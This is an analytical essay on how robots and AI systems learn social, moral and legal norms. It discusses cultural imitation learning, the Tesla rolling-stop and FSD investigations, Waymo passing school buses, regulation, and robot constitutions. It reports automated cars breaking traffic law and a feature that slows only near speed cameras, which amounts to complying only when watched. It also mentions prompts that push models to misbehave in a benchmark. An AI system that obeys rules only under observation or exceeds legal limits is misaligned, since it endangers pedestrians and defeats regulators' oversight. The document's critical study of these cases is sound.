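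People also judge whether a norm makes sense in a new situation. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents learned existing norms and then simply followed them. The paper suggests that machines should instead follow learned rules in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that judgement should, in principle, cope with change better than fixed rules. Either way, the robot needs evidence that practice has changed, and its own behaviour can distort that evidence. If the robots keep Anna's chair free after she has left, new residents may assume it belongs to someone.

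### Learning the conduct of a cultural group

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether a program could learn a cultural difference just from what people do. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen, and one has to walk much further for onions. The chef on the easier side can help by putting an onion on a bridge between them, but this takes time away from her own soup. In the first 60-second round, each participant played on the easier side, and a computer-controlled partner called for help.

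Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers then trained one agent on each group using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. On a scale where onions in the agent's own pot are worth 1, the agent trained on Latino players valued the other chef having an onion at 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the agent trained on White players.

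Oliveira and colleagues applied both reward functions, without further training, to six new kitchen layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. In every layout, the agent trained on Latino players assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the other agent did.

They also tried a task without a kitchen, in which the agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent starts with 2. Both have expenses at every step and receive a salary from time to time, but the poorer agent's salary is much smaller. At each step, the agent can keep its money or donate one unit. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often, and both trained agents gave more when they had plenty and the poorer agent was running out.

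This last result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers matched the features by hand, turning "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource", and reused the values. The program didn't discover for itself that onions and money have something in common. The researchers also didn't check whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way in the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues themselves cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played an economic game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

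The study covers only two groups and one value, altruism, in a game where players who shared lost time but no money. Other influences were at least as strong as culture. Men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. The cultural difference remained when the researchers controlled for gender, but the same method could equally have produced a "male" and a "female" agent. Players also shared much more after the computer-controlled chef had helped them in an earlier round.

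It is also unclear whether the agents learned a norm. The researchers recorded how often people shared, but not whether those people expected others to share or would have disapproved of anyone who didn't. The two groups may simply have had different habits or preferences.

### Whose conduct to learn

People in the same household may have quite different norms, so the robot can't learn a single local culture. Suppose a grandmother wants the robot to stay 1.2 metres away when it passes, and her grandson is happy with 0.4 metres. The average, 0.8 metres, is too close for her and makes the robot take an unnecessary detour around him. The robot's recordings might also give less weight to people who move around less. If it passes the grandson 40 times a day and the grandmother four times, the recorded distances average 0.47 metres rather than 0.8.

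For norms about how to treat one person, such as distance, touch or forms of address, the robot should learn from that person. It can start from the household average and move towards her own preference as evidence comes in:

estimate = (n × her average + k × household average) / (n + k)

n is the number of times the robot has observed her, and k determines how quickly it stops relying on the household average. With k at 4 and a household average of 0.8 metres, the robot would stay 1.1 metres from her after observing her 12 times.

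Starting from an ethnic group's average would be riskier. In the *Overcooked* study, the two groups' averages differed by 0.10 onions per soup, but individuals varied more than that within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.28 among Latino players and 0.21 among White players. A robot that treated people as typical of their group would often be wrong about them, and they might reasonably resent it.

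Because different contexts activate different norms, a household robot can follow one set in the grandmother's room and another in her grandson's. This doesn't work for things they share. If she doesn't eat pork and he does, the robot can't average their norms to decide whether to fry bacon in the only pan. Following the stricter norm is often a small burden, since he can buy a second pan. But if the robot did this for everything, everyone would have to live by the strictest person's norms, so the family has to settle some of these questions itself.

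The best-known evidence on how moral preferences differ between countries comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should hit. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on roughly 40 million decisions by people from 233 countries and territories. Overall, respondents preferred to save more people over fewer and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

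These results show that a car maker can't assume one country's preferences hold everywhere, but they don't show that each country needs its own version of the car. The respondents were volunteers, many of them young, educated men, and averaging a country's answers hides disagreements within it, just as averaging a household's does. We also learn little about everyday norms from the experiment, because most drivers never have to choose whom to kill.

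### When to refuse a local norm

The Moral Machine also shows why a robot shouldn't adopt every local preference. In countries with greater economic inequality, respondents more strongly preferred to save people of high social status. A car that learned this preference would match local opinion but put poor people at greater risk. In 2017, a German government ethics commission had already rejected any choice between victims based on personal features such as age or sex.

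The distinction between important and silly rules settles some easy cases. If a family wants the robot to bow to guests or never to touch the good teapot, it can comply, because this burdens nobody much. But a rule can be silly in Hadfield-Menell's sense and still do harm, because the definition is based only on whether compliance benefits others, not on how it affects the person who complies. One of the paper's examples is a norm that people cover their heads in public, which can be a heavy burden on a woman who doesn't want to. A robot could fetch her scarf when she asks for it, but it shouldn't report her to her family when she goes out without it.

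Disapproval is a poor guide to which norms a robot should learn, because people enforce bad norms too. Staff who discuss residents as if they weren't there may roll their eyes at a colleague who objects. Oliveira and colleagues suggest adding filters to what a system learns and does, to block conduct that is discriminatory, illegal or contrary to a society's principles. Because of the is-ought problem, engineers can't derive those filters from observation alone.

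A sensible test is to ask who loses out under a norm and whether they can object. Under the norm about Anna's armchair, the other residents lose a window seat, but they can complain. When staff talk over residents, the residents lose out, and those with dementia may be unable to complain. A robot that detects such a case can decline to join in and refer the question to someone who represents the residents. It will miss some cases, since people who can't object also give it little disapproval to learn from.

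## Legal norms: written law and common practice

Legislatures write legal norms down, and police and courts enforce them, so they ought to be easier for a robot to follow than the norm about Anna's armchair. But people often break the law in ways that everyone around them accepts, so an engineer who works from the text of the law and one who works from recordings of people's behaviour will build robots that behave differently. Both can claim to have followed local norms.

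Driving is the hardest common example. American traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, even at an empty crossroads. Many drivers slow to walking pace, look around and roll on, and other drivers rarely mind. Suppose 80 of 100 recorded drivers roll through, and a full stop takes three seconds longer. A cloned policy that always takes the most probable action will roll through every time. With the corridor formula and one point per second, inverse reinforcement learning makes the odds of rolling exp(3 − w) to 1. These have to equal 4 to 1, so

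w = 3 − ln 4 ≈ 1.6

The program has inferred that the offence is about as bad as a 1.6-second delay. A program that searches for prohibitions will not find one here, because most of the drivers would have broken it. More recordings of the same kind would only make these programs more confident in these conclusions.

Engineers could discard the 80 drivers who rolled through and train the robot on the other 20. That would probably work, but the engineers would be using the statute to decide which drivers to copy, so the norm would still come from the statute even though the robot stored it in network weights.

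Recordings also show people obeying the law both out of respect for it and out of fear of getting caught. If drivers keep to the limit only near speed cameras, a robot may learn to look for cameras. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November 2026 that describe a similar feature in Tesla's cars. The car can slow down when it detects a speed camera, which would be of little use if it always obeyed the limit. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows down there.

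Common practice can help a robot interpret the law. Statutes often require a "reasonable" speed or a "safe" distance, and recordings of careful drivers show what those words mean on a wet road. The recordings are much less useful where the law gives a number or an explicit command.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because engineers had written a function for it, not because the cars had learned to do so from people. The evidence is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted on 27 January 2022 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The recall covered 53,822 cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives under a human driver's supervision.

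Tesla wrote that it had designed the "rolling stop" function to take the car through a junction at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

1. The function was switched on in the car's settings.
2. The junction was an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
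6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Neural networks may well have detected the pedestrians, but the decision to roll through followed an encoded rule. Tesla introduced the rule in October 2020 and decided on 20 January 2022 to disable it, after two meetings with NHTSA that month. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the rule.

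Encoding rules doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour. Tesla's engineers wrote a common offence into a readable rule, with more safeguards than most drivers would use. The problem continued after the rule was disabled. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the FSD test software, partly because they might not stop completely and didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

### The investigations since 2025

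On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD that covered an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most commonly, the cars drove through red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. Some stopped at a red light, then drove on before it changed. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

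NHTSA had received 62 complaints by 3 December, when it sent Tesla a long list of questions to answer by 19 January 2026. In February, Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had obtained a second extension. Neither NHTSA's opening document nor its letter gives a cause or describes the behaviour as learned.

Few drivers turn into oncoming traffic, so FSD is unlikely to have learned this from human demonstrations, even though Tesla now calls the software an "end-to-end driving network". It may instead have misread a signal or relied on a faulty map, and NHTSA asked Tesla about both possibilities.

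Speeding near schools would be a better example of cars copying human drivers, since many drivers do it. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) reports four incidents and no crashes. NHTSA has to grant or reject the petition by about 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026). Four incidents are too few to show a pattern, let alone that the cars learned to speed from people.

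### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2,000 of Waymo's driverless taxis after one of them drove past a stopped bus in Georgia. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

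Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car would sometimes stop or slow for a school bus as it should, but its software would then classify it as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and it would drive on while the school bus's stop arm was still out.

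Both norms are sensible, and neither came from copying bad drivers. The feature for priority vehicles had existed for some time, but it produced this behaviour only after the change to the predictions. Waymo's report doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was learned. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way, much as in a rulebook.

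Waymo knew of no collisions, but it linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) adds that Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes this violation, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children, while four other vehicles went past. The car sent a query to a remote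 assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by another vehicle.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was examining whether the recall had worked, this time for 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, so if NHTSA counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards, most of them could fall after the update even if the rate had dropped.

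### When to match other drivers

A robot car that ignores how everyone else drives can be dangerous. Suppose traffic on a motorway moves at 75 mph where the limit is 65, with 20 cars per mile in each lane. If a robot keeps to 65, about 200 cars an hour will come up behind it in its lane and have to brake or pull out. At 75 mph, the robot avoids those encounters, but it would hit a stationary object with a third more energy than at 65.

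The case for speeding here depends entirely on the other cars. It weakens as robots become more common, because many law-abiding robots will slow the motorway, and the remaining human drivers will have less reason to expect traffic to move at 75.

Outside a school, the danger comes from the speed itself. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 20 mph, the car stops just in time. From 30 mph, it covers 13.4 metres before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 28 mph, whether or not other drivers were also doing 30.

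A designer should ask whether the risk comes from driving differently from others or from the act itself, and who bears that risk. Drivers on a motorway mostly take part in the practice that endangers them, but children getting off a bus gain nothing from drivers' habit of passing it. The Waymo car in Austin had no safety reason to copy the four vehicles that passed the bus.

Under this test, the rolling stop mostly copies an offence. Tesla's function worked only when no relevant cars were moving nearby, so the car had little traffic to match. The best argument for rolling is that a driver behind may expect it and hit a car that stops completely. Braking early and gently would avoid most of that risk. A full stop also gives the software more time to detect a cyclist it missed at first.

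A car with a good crash record may still break the law. Electrek cites a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in which Waymo's cars crashed significantly less often than people do. Yet Waymo had to recall its fleet for passing school buses. The recall mattered despite the low crash rate, because parents need to be able to rely on cars stopping every time.

### What regulators ask of robots that learn

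NHTSA's cases concern cars already on the road. China and the European Union have also written requirements for how developers build robots that learn.

In 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports that the guidelines include additional provisions for highly autonomous robots, such as those that keep learning in use. In early December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a draft ethics standard for humanoid robots. The standard would be mandatory and is open for public comment. HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that the robot makers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped to draft it.

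The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January in the original text. It covers many industrial and service robots but not ordinary cars, and has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic".

| | China's research guidelines | China's draft standard for humanoids | EU Machinery Regulation |
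|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Learning must not take the robot beyond human supervision, and developers may not optimise for longer use or emotional attachment | The robot may not encourage emotional dependence | The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and learning may not change safety settings in a hazardous way |
| Records | Developers must make responsibility for failures traceable | Each robot has a tamper-proof identification number | The machine records data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year, and a log of safety software versions, kept for five |
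| Human intervention | People can pause, adjust or stop the robot, and must confirm its actions at specified points | The user confirms intimate contact in advance and can switch off the emotional mode with one touch | People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe |

These rules mostly let developers train a policy however they like, as long as it stays within limits that people have set. Suppose a care robot's permitted movement space excludes bathrooms. Even if its network has learned from nurses to enter one after someone falls, the robot must stay outside. Critics complain about this rigidity, and the manufacturer has to decide beforehand whether to allow the robot into bathrooms.

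The ban on optimising for attachment applies to the reward function. An inspector could check whether the developers gave the robot points for each extra hour of company. But a robot that earns points for users' satisfaction might learn to make lonely people depend on it, even if its reward function doesn't mention attachment.

Some of the Chinese requirements also cover behaviour that human demonstrators wouldn't show. Under the draft standard, a humanoid must identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on, which a nurse would have no reason to demonstrate. Nurses also don't usually obtain formal confirmation each time they help someone wash. Engineers would have to get these norms from the text.

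Privacy and auditing can also conflict. 24 Chasa (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper, reports that the Chinese draft would require personal data to be deleted within set periods and everything stored on a robot to be irreversibly erased when it is retired. That protects residents, but it could destroy the only recording that shows why a robot dropped someone. The drafters will need to specify how long accident records must be kept.

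It is also unclear how much of this applies to a network whose weights the manufacturer fixes before sale, because the EU regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Training produced the network's behaviour, but the network doesn't evolve in use. A robot that keeps learning in someone's home is a much clearer case. If self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body has to assess the machine before it can go on sale.

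### Auditing rules and testing behaviour

An auditor who reads the seven conditions of Tesla's rolling stop knows when the car is supposed to break the law. She can object to one condition, such as the 30 mph limit, and check that the next version has changed it. Nobody can read a network's weights this way. If a network had learned to make rolling stops, she would have to discover the conditions by testing it at many junctions, and she might not think to test some situations, such as a school crossing at dusk.

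But a readable rule helps only if someone with authority reads it. Tesla's function was in use for 15 months before the company decided to remove it. Reading a rule also doesn't show whether the robot applies it correctly, as the Legislated Planner's errors about the cube's position showed.

Defenders of learning can reply that regulators should test a robot's behaviour, however it is produced, just as examiners test how people drive. NHTSA mostly works this way too. In its 2025 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA asked for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including how the software classified each signal, what it planned to do and what warnings it gave the driver. NHTSA also asked for every relevant software change, with the reason for it, and an account of how consistently the system obeys traffic law. Failing to respond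 can cost a company $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million.

This reply is largely right, and it also applies to encoded rules. A learned system can meet most of these demands if its maker keeps good records and can replay them, and repeatability helps with the replay. But some of the questions are based on the assumption that the software has a separate step that identifies the traffic light. If a single network turns camera images directly into steering, its maker may have no reliable record of what colour the system detected.

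Testing for rare violations is also slow. To be 95% confident that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. The next software update may make the result outdated. Waymo's cars started to pass school buses after an update to their predictions. A robot that learns every day may never again have exactly the policy the tester examined. That is a good reason for the EU to require limits that learning can't change.

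Testers also need a standard. Statutes provide one for red lights and school buses, so written law is useful even if it is not encoded in the robot. Regulators have no such statute for testing whether a care robot treats people in a humiliating way.

### Who is responsible

None of this lets a company blame the people its robot learned from. Drivers whose trips are in a training set never agreed to set an example, and they can't correct the robot. The company chose the recordings, released the policy trained on them and can replace it. American recall law also applies to vehicles with safety defects, and a learned habit can be such a defect as easily as a written rule can.

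Responsibility is harder to divide when a person is involved in the decision. NHTSA treats the driver of a Tesla with FSD as fully responsible for obeying traffic law, because the driver is supposed to supervise the software. But it is investigating whether the software breaks the law so suddenly that nobody could step in. In Austin, the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, but Waymo designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a car past a bus full of children. Requiring a human to confirm an action, as the Chinese guidelines do, gives investigators someone to question, but it makes the robot safer only if that person can see enough, and has enough time, to answer correctly.

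## Combining learned conduct with explicit limits

The Chinese and European requirements combine learning with written limits. Engineers can combine the two in several ways, which differ in what determines the robot's action when its learned behaviour conflicts with the limits.

| Combination | What training supplies | What people can read | What settles the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | A principle, from cases that experts have judged | The principle | The principle |
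| Filtered policy | Movements, from demonstrations | The limits | The filter that enforces the limits |
| Interpreted principles | General knowledge, from text and images | The principles | A model's reading of the principles |

A resident has ordered a care robot to stay out of her bathroom. She is still inside and has been silent for twenty minutes. A robot with learned rules weighs the harm it might prevent against her wishes, using a principle that a program extracted from experts' verdicts on other cases. A robot with a filtered policy stays outside if the filter blocks entry, whatever action its network selects. With interpreted principles, a model receives a sentence such as "Respect residents' privacy unless someone's life may be at risk" and determines whether the silence meets that exception.

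### Rules learned from judged cases

People can often agree about a case without being able to state the principle behind their verdict. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built GenEth to find such principles. Ethicists describe a case to the program, score each possible action on the duties involved, and say which action is right. The program then uses inductive logic programming to search for a logical rule that fits every verdict. According to *GENETH*, the rule should be no more specific than the cases require, so that it can also help with cases nobody has judged.

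Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes an early robot that the Andersons built by this method. The robot, a NAO humanoid, reminded patients to take their medicine and emailed an overseer, typically a doctor, if they refused. Its three duties were to prevent harm, secure the benefit of the medicine, and respect the patient's autonomy.

The scores below are invented to illustrate the method. Each action gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic. Telling the doctor scores +1 for preventing harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while accepting her refusal scores −1, −1 and +1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives +2, +2 and −2. Two more cases complete the example.

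| Medicine refused | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | +2 | +2 | −2 | Tell the doctor |
| Vitamin pill | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept the refusal |
| Drug that would greatly improve her walking | 0 | +4 | −2 | Tell the doctor |

The program starts with the broadest rule, "Always tell the doctor", which is wrong about the vitamin pill. It therefore looks for the lowest threshold that excludes that case. On harm, the vitamin pill scores 0, so a threshold of 1 is enough. But this also excludes the walking drug, so the program adds an alternative based on benefit, where the vitamin pill scores 2 and the threshold has to be 3. The result is

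tell the doctor if harm ≥ 1 or benefit ≥ 3

The Andersons' program derived a similar principle from its own cases. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

The doctor tells the robot how much harm a missed dose could do and how long that would take, and gives the same information about the benefit. The robot updates its scores as time passes. For example, a harm score that rises steadily from 0 to 2 over eight hours crosses the threshold of 1 after four hours.

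The made-up rule also leaves out autonomy, because autonomy had the same score in all three cases and couldn't distinguish them. Suppose another patient has strong private reasons for keeping her refusal from the doctor, and the likely harm is slight, so that the differences are +1, 0 and −4. The robot would still send the email. An ethicist who objected could add the case, and the program would then apply the harm threshold only where the autonomy score is −3 or higher. But somebody has to think of the case first, just as with an exception to a hand-written rule.

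The Andersons checked GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test". Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about what a machine should do. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%. That is high agreement for moral questions, but the test described every case in words, so it didn't show whether a robot could recognise such a case. It also measured agreement only with ethicists, and patients might have answered differently.

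This method avoids an important weakness of imitation. A carer who skips hand disinfection when she is busy doesn't teach the robot to skip it, because the ethicists judge what she should have done. Somebody still has to choose the ethicists and defend their verdicts, so the is-ought problem remains, but it is explicit. The robot can also cite its principle if a patient asks why it emailed her doctor.

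The method keeps most of the brittleness of written rules. The Andersons hope that a robot could also use a principle for sharing a television remote to decide who gets to read a new book first, which seems reasonable because the same duties apply. The principle wouldn't help with a duty that nobody had entered, such as keeping a secret. The Andersons also think machines should not make autonomous decisions in situations where ethicists disagree.

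### A learned policy with a filter

Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer could overrule a hand-written controller, and engineers can put a similar check on a policy learned from demonstrations. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied how such a check affects a vision-language-action model (VLA).

Their filter keeps a robot arm from hitting obstacles. Software finds the obstacle in the camera image, measures its distance and draws an ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid surrounds the robot's hand. The filter tracks a number h, which is positive while the two ellipsoids are apart, and allows only actions that satisfy

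rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α(h) is a function that shrinks to zero as h does, so the robot has to approach more slowly the closer it gets. Suppose h is the gap in centimetres and α(h) is 2h per second. At a gap of 10 cm, the hand may approach at up to 20 cm per second, and at 1 cm, at up to 2 cm per second. If the VLA outputs a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. For example, if the action would move the hand towards the obstacle at 30 cm per second from 10 cm away, the filter reduces the approach speed to 20 cm per second and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. The hand never reaches the obstacle, provided the measurements are right and the arm moves as the formula assumes.

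A filter can stop the robot from hitting things but leave it unable to finish its job. If every demonstrator moved a sponge straight to a basket, the policy has learned what to do along that path. When an obstacle blocks the way, the filter pushes the robot's hand off that path, and the policy must then act from positions that no demonstrator visited. The same kind of distribution shift makes errors add up in behaviour cloning, but here the filter causes it.

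Huang and colleagues propose collecting the same number of demonstrations over a wider range of paths. They prove that this brings the training situations closer to those the filtered robot will meet. The proof is short because it assumes the added demonstrations are already closer to those situations than the original ones are. It also doesn't show that a closer match leads to more success, so the method's support comes mainly from the experiments.

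They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the shortest path in every run. Each model had 50 ordinary demonstrations of the task and 150 additional ones of one of these kinds:

- Direct demonstrations took the shortest path, and any obstacles stood out of the way.
- Varied demonstrations curved or swung to the left or right, with nothing in the way.
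- Detour demonstrations went over or round an obstacle that blocked the path.

The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

| Model and task | Direct, no filter | Direct, filter | Varied, filter | Detours, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
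| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the models trained on direct demonstrations collided in every run, though they sometimes still finished the task. Adding the filter eliminated the collisions but often prevented the models from finishing. π0.5 closed the drawer in 45% of runs without the filter, hitting the obstacle each time, but in only 5% with it. The filter reduced GR00T N1.5's performance less, and its completion rate for the sponge task hardly changed.

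Varied demonstrations helped even though none included a blocked path, so engineers don't have to predict every obstacle to prepare a policy for the filter's corrections. Part of the benefit carried over between tasks. When π0.5 learned detours for the sponge task but only direct paths for the drawer task, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

The filter was still necessary even with better demonstrations. When the researchers removed it from π0.5 in the sponge task, the varied version avoided collisions in 80% of runs and the detour version in 65%. With obstacles unlike those in training, the rates fell to 50% and 35%.

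All 240 filtered runs in the table were free of collisions. If these runs are representative, the true collision rate is probably below about 1.2%. That is encouraging for an arm at a table, but a robot that passes people hundreds of times a day would need much stronger evidence. The filter's guarantee covers only the robot's hand and the obstacle that the software detects, not the elbow or a glass that the camera misses.

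A filter makes up for the most serious omission in demonstrations of good conduct, because it can prohibit collisions without anyone having to show the robot one. If engineers change the limits, however, Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the policy may need new demonstrations to stay useful.

The robot can still copy bad conduct that the limits don't cover. For example, a filter based on distance would let it copy carers who discuss residents in front of them, because talking involves no contact. The limits are also as brittle as other written rules. If the filter forbade all contact with residents, the robot couldn't catch one who was falling.

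*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) adds that filters which block unsafe actions interrupt the task, and have trouble when a harmless instruction leads to danger partway through. Suppose someone asks a robot to boil an egg and a tea towel slides towards the hob. Blocking the robot's next movement doesn't help, because the robot has to notice the towel and move it.

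### Principles that a model interprets

A model that can read might apply a sentence such as "Keep flammable things away from heat" to the tea towel without a rule about towels. Google DeepMind has tried this with "robot constitutions", lists of written principles that a model consults when judging what a robot should do.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues had models write the principles. They used models to generate undesirable situations from photographs of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. Their software then drafted rules from this material and amended them to add nuance. For instance, a first draft might forbid handing anyone a hot drink, and an amendment might allow it for an adult who has asked for one and can hold the cup. This resembles adding "unless" to a SLEEC rule, but a program searches for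 the exceptions, so it can consider far more of them than a committee could.

The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about which actions are safe or desirable. With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by people. Sermanet and his colleagues also argue that constitutions are a good way to govern robots because people can read and modify them.

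A companion study by three of the same researchers, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), shows how much a constitution can change a model's answers. The researchers turned key decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, into questions. Models agreed with human judgements 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. When a prompt pushed the models to misbehave, agreement was 23.3% without one and 92.3% with one. However, the models were answering questions about imagined situations, which is much easier than noticing a hazard during a task, such as a towel near a hob while making lunch.

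*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a later version of the benchmark that uses text, pictures and video. The three best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. On video, GPT-5 did 40% worse and Claude Opus 4.1 did 27% worse.

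Another part of the benchmark gave the models explicit limits for a particular robot. In one example, each arm could carry 10 kg, the robot had to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and it could not lift anything heavier. The model then saw a picture and had to point to the objects the robot was allowed to lift. Across 164 such pictures with various limits, the best model broke the stated limit 38.6% of the time and the worst 75%.

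These limits were much more exact than "Respect residents' privacy". The models failed partly because they had to judge weight or grip from a picture, where a hand-written filter would also fail, and partly because they reasoned badly. In one case, a robot had a sensitive gripper that must not touch anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a smoking climbing rope. The model identified the rope as dangerous but misinterpreted the request as a task to find the dangerous object, so it pointed at the smoking part.

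Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors with only 200 training examples. They taught a model to list every object in the picture, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. They also penalised it for pointing at a forbidden object. It then broke the limits less often than any other model they tested, and its reasoning was about half as long. In the rope example, it pointed to the metal clips instead.

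Developers have since replaced the models in this test. Google's newer robot models, released in July 2026, come with a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planning model stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and let it resume once the area was clear. They also report that it follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. These are Google's claims about its own product.

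*ARC* (2026) argues that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The paper promotes its own governance scheme, but the objection is sound. A model's training may cover the fact that people value privacy but not which rooms a particular care home has closed to robots.

Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, from reasoning about hazards to separate systems that avoid collisions. This lets a model handle norms that are hard to write down while simpler software enforces those that engineers can measure. If the model misreads a principle, the robot may still be rude or enter the wrong room, but it is less likely to hit anyone.

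In the constitution it published for its language model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic explains why it prefers a similar mixture. It accepts that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to identify. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can lead to bad results where they don't serve their purpose. Anthropic also worries that narrow rules may shape a model's character in unintended ways. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about people's needs. Anthropic therefore relies on judgement in most cases and keeps a few absolute prohibitions where mistakes would do too much harm, such as one against helping to create weapons with the potential for mass casualties.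 Claude can always satisfy all of these prohibitions at once by refusing to act, but a robot can't safely stop halfway through lifting a resident out of a bath.

Interpreted principles avoid much of the rigidity of written rules, because a model can apply one sentence to thousands of situations and recognise exceptions that nobody listed. They also let the people in a care home object to a principle in plain language. But a person who reads the principle still doesn't know how the model will apply it, and a software update may change that even if the text stays the same. The model also has to notice that a principle applies. In the NormAct tests, general norms from a database barely helped, but cues about the particular scene did help.

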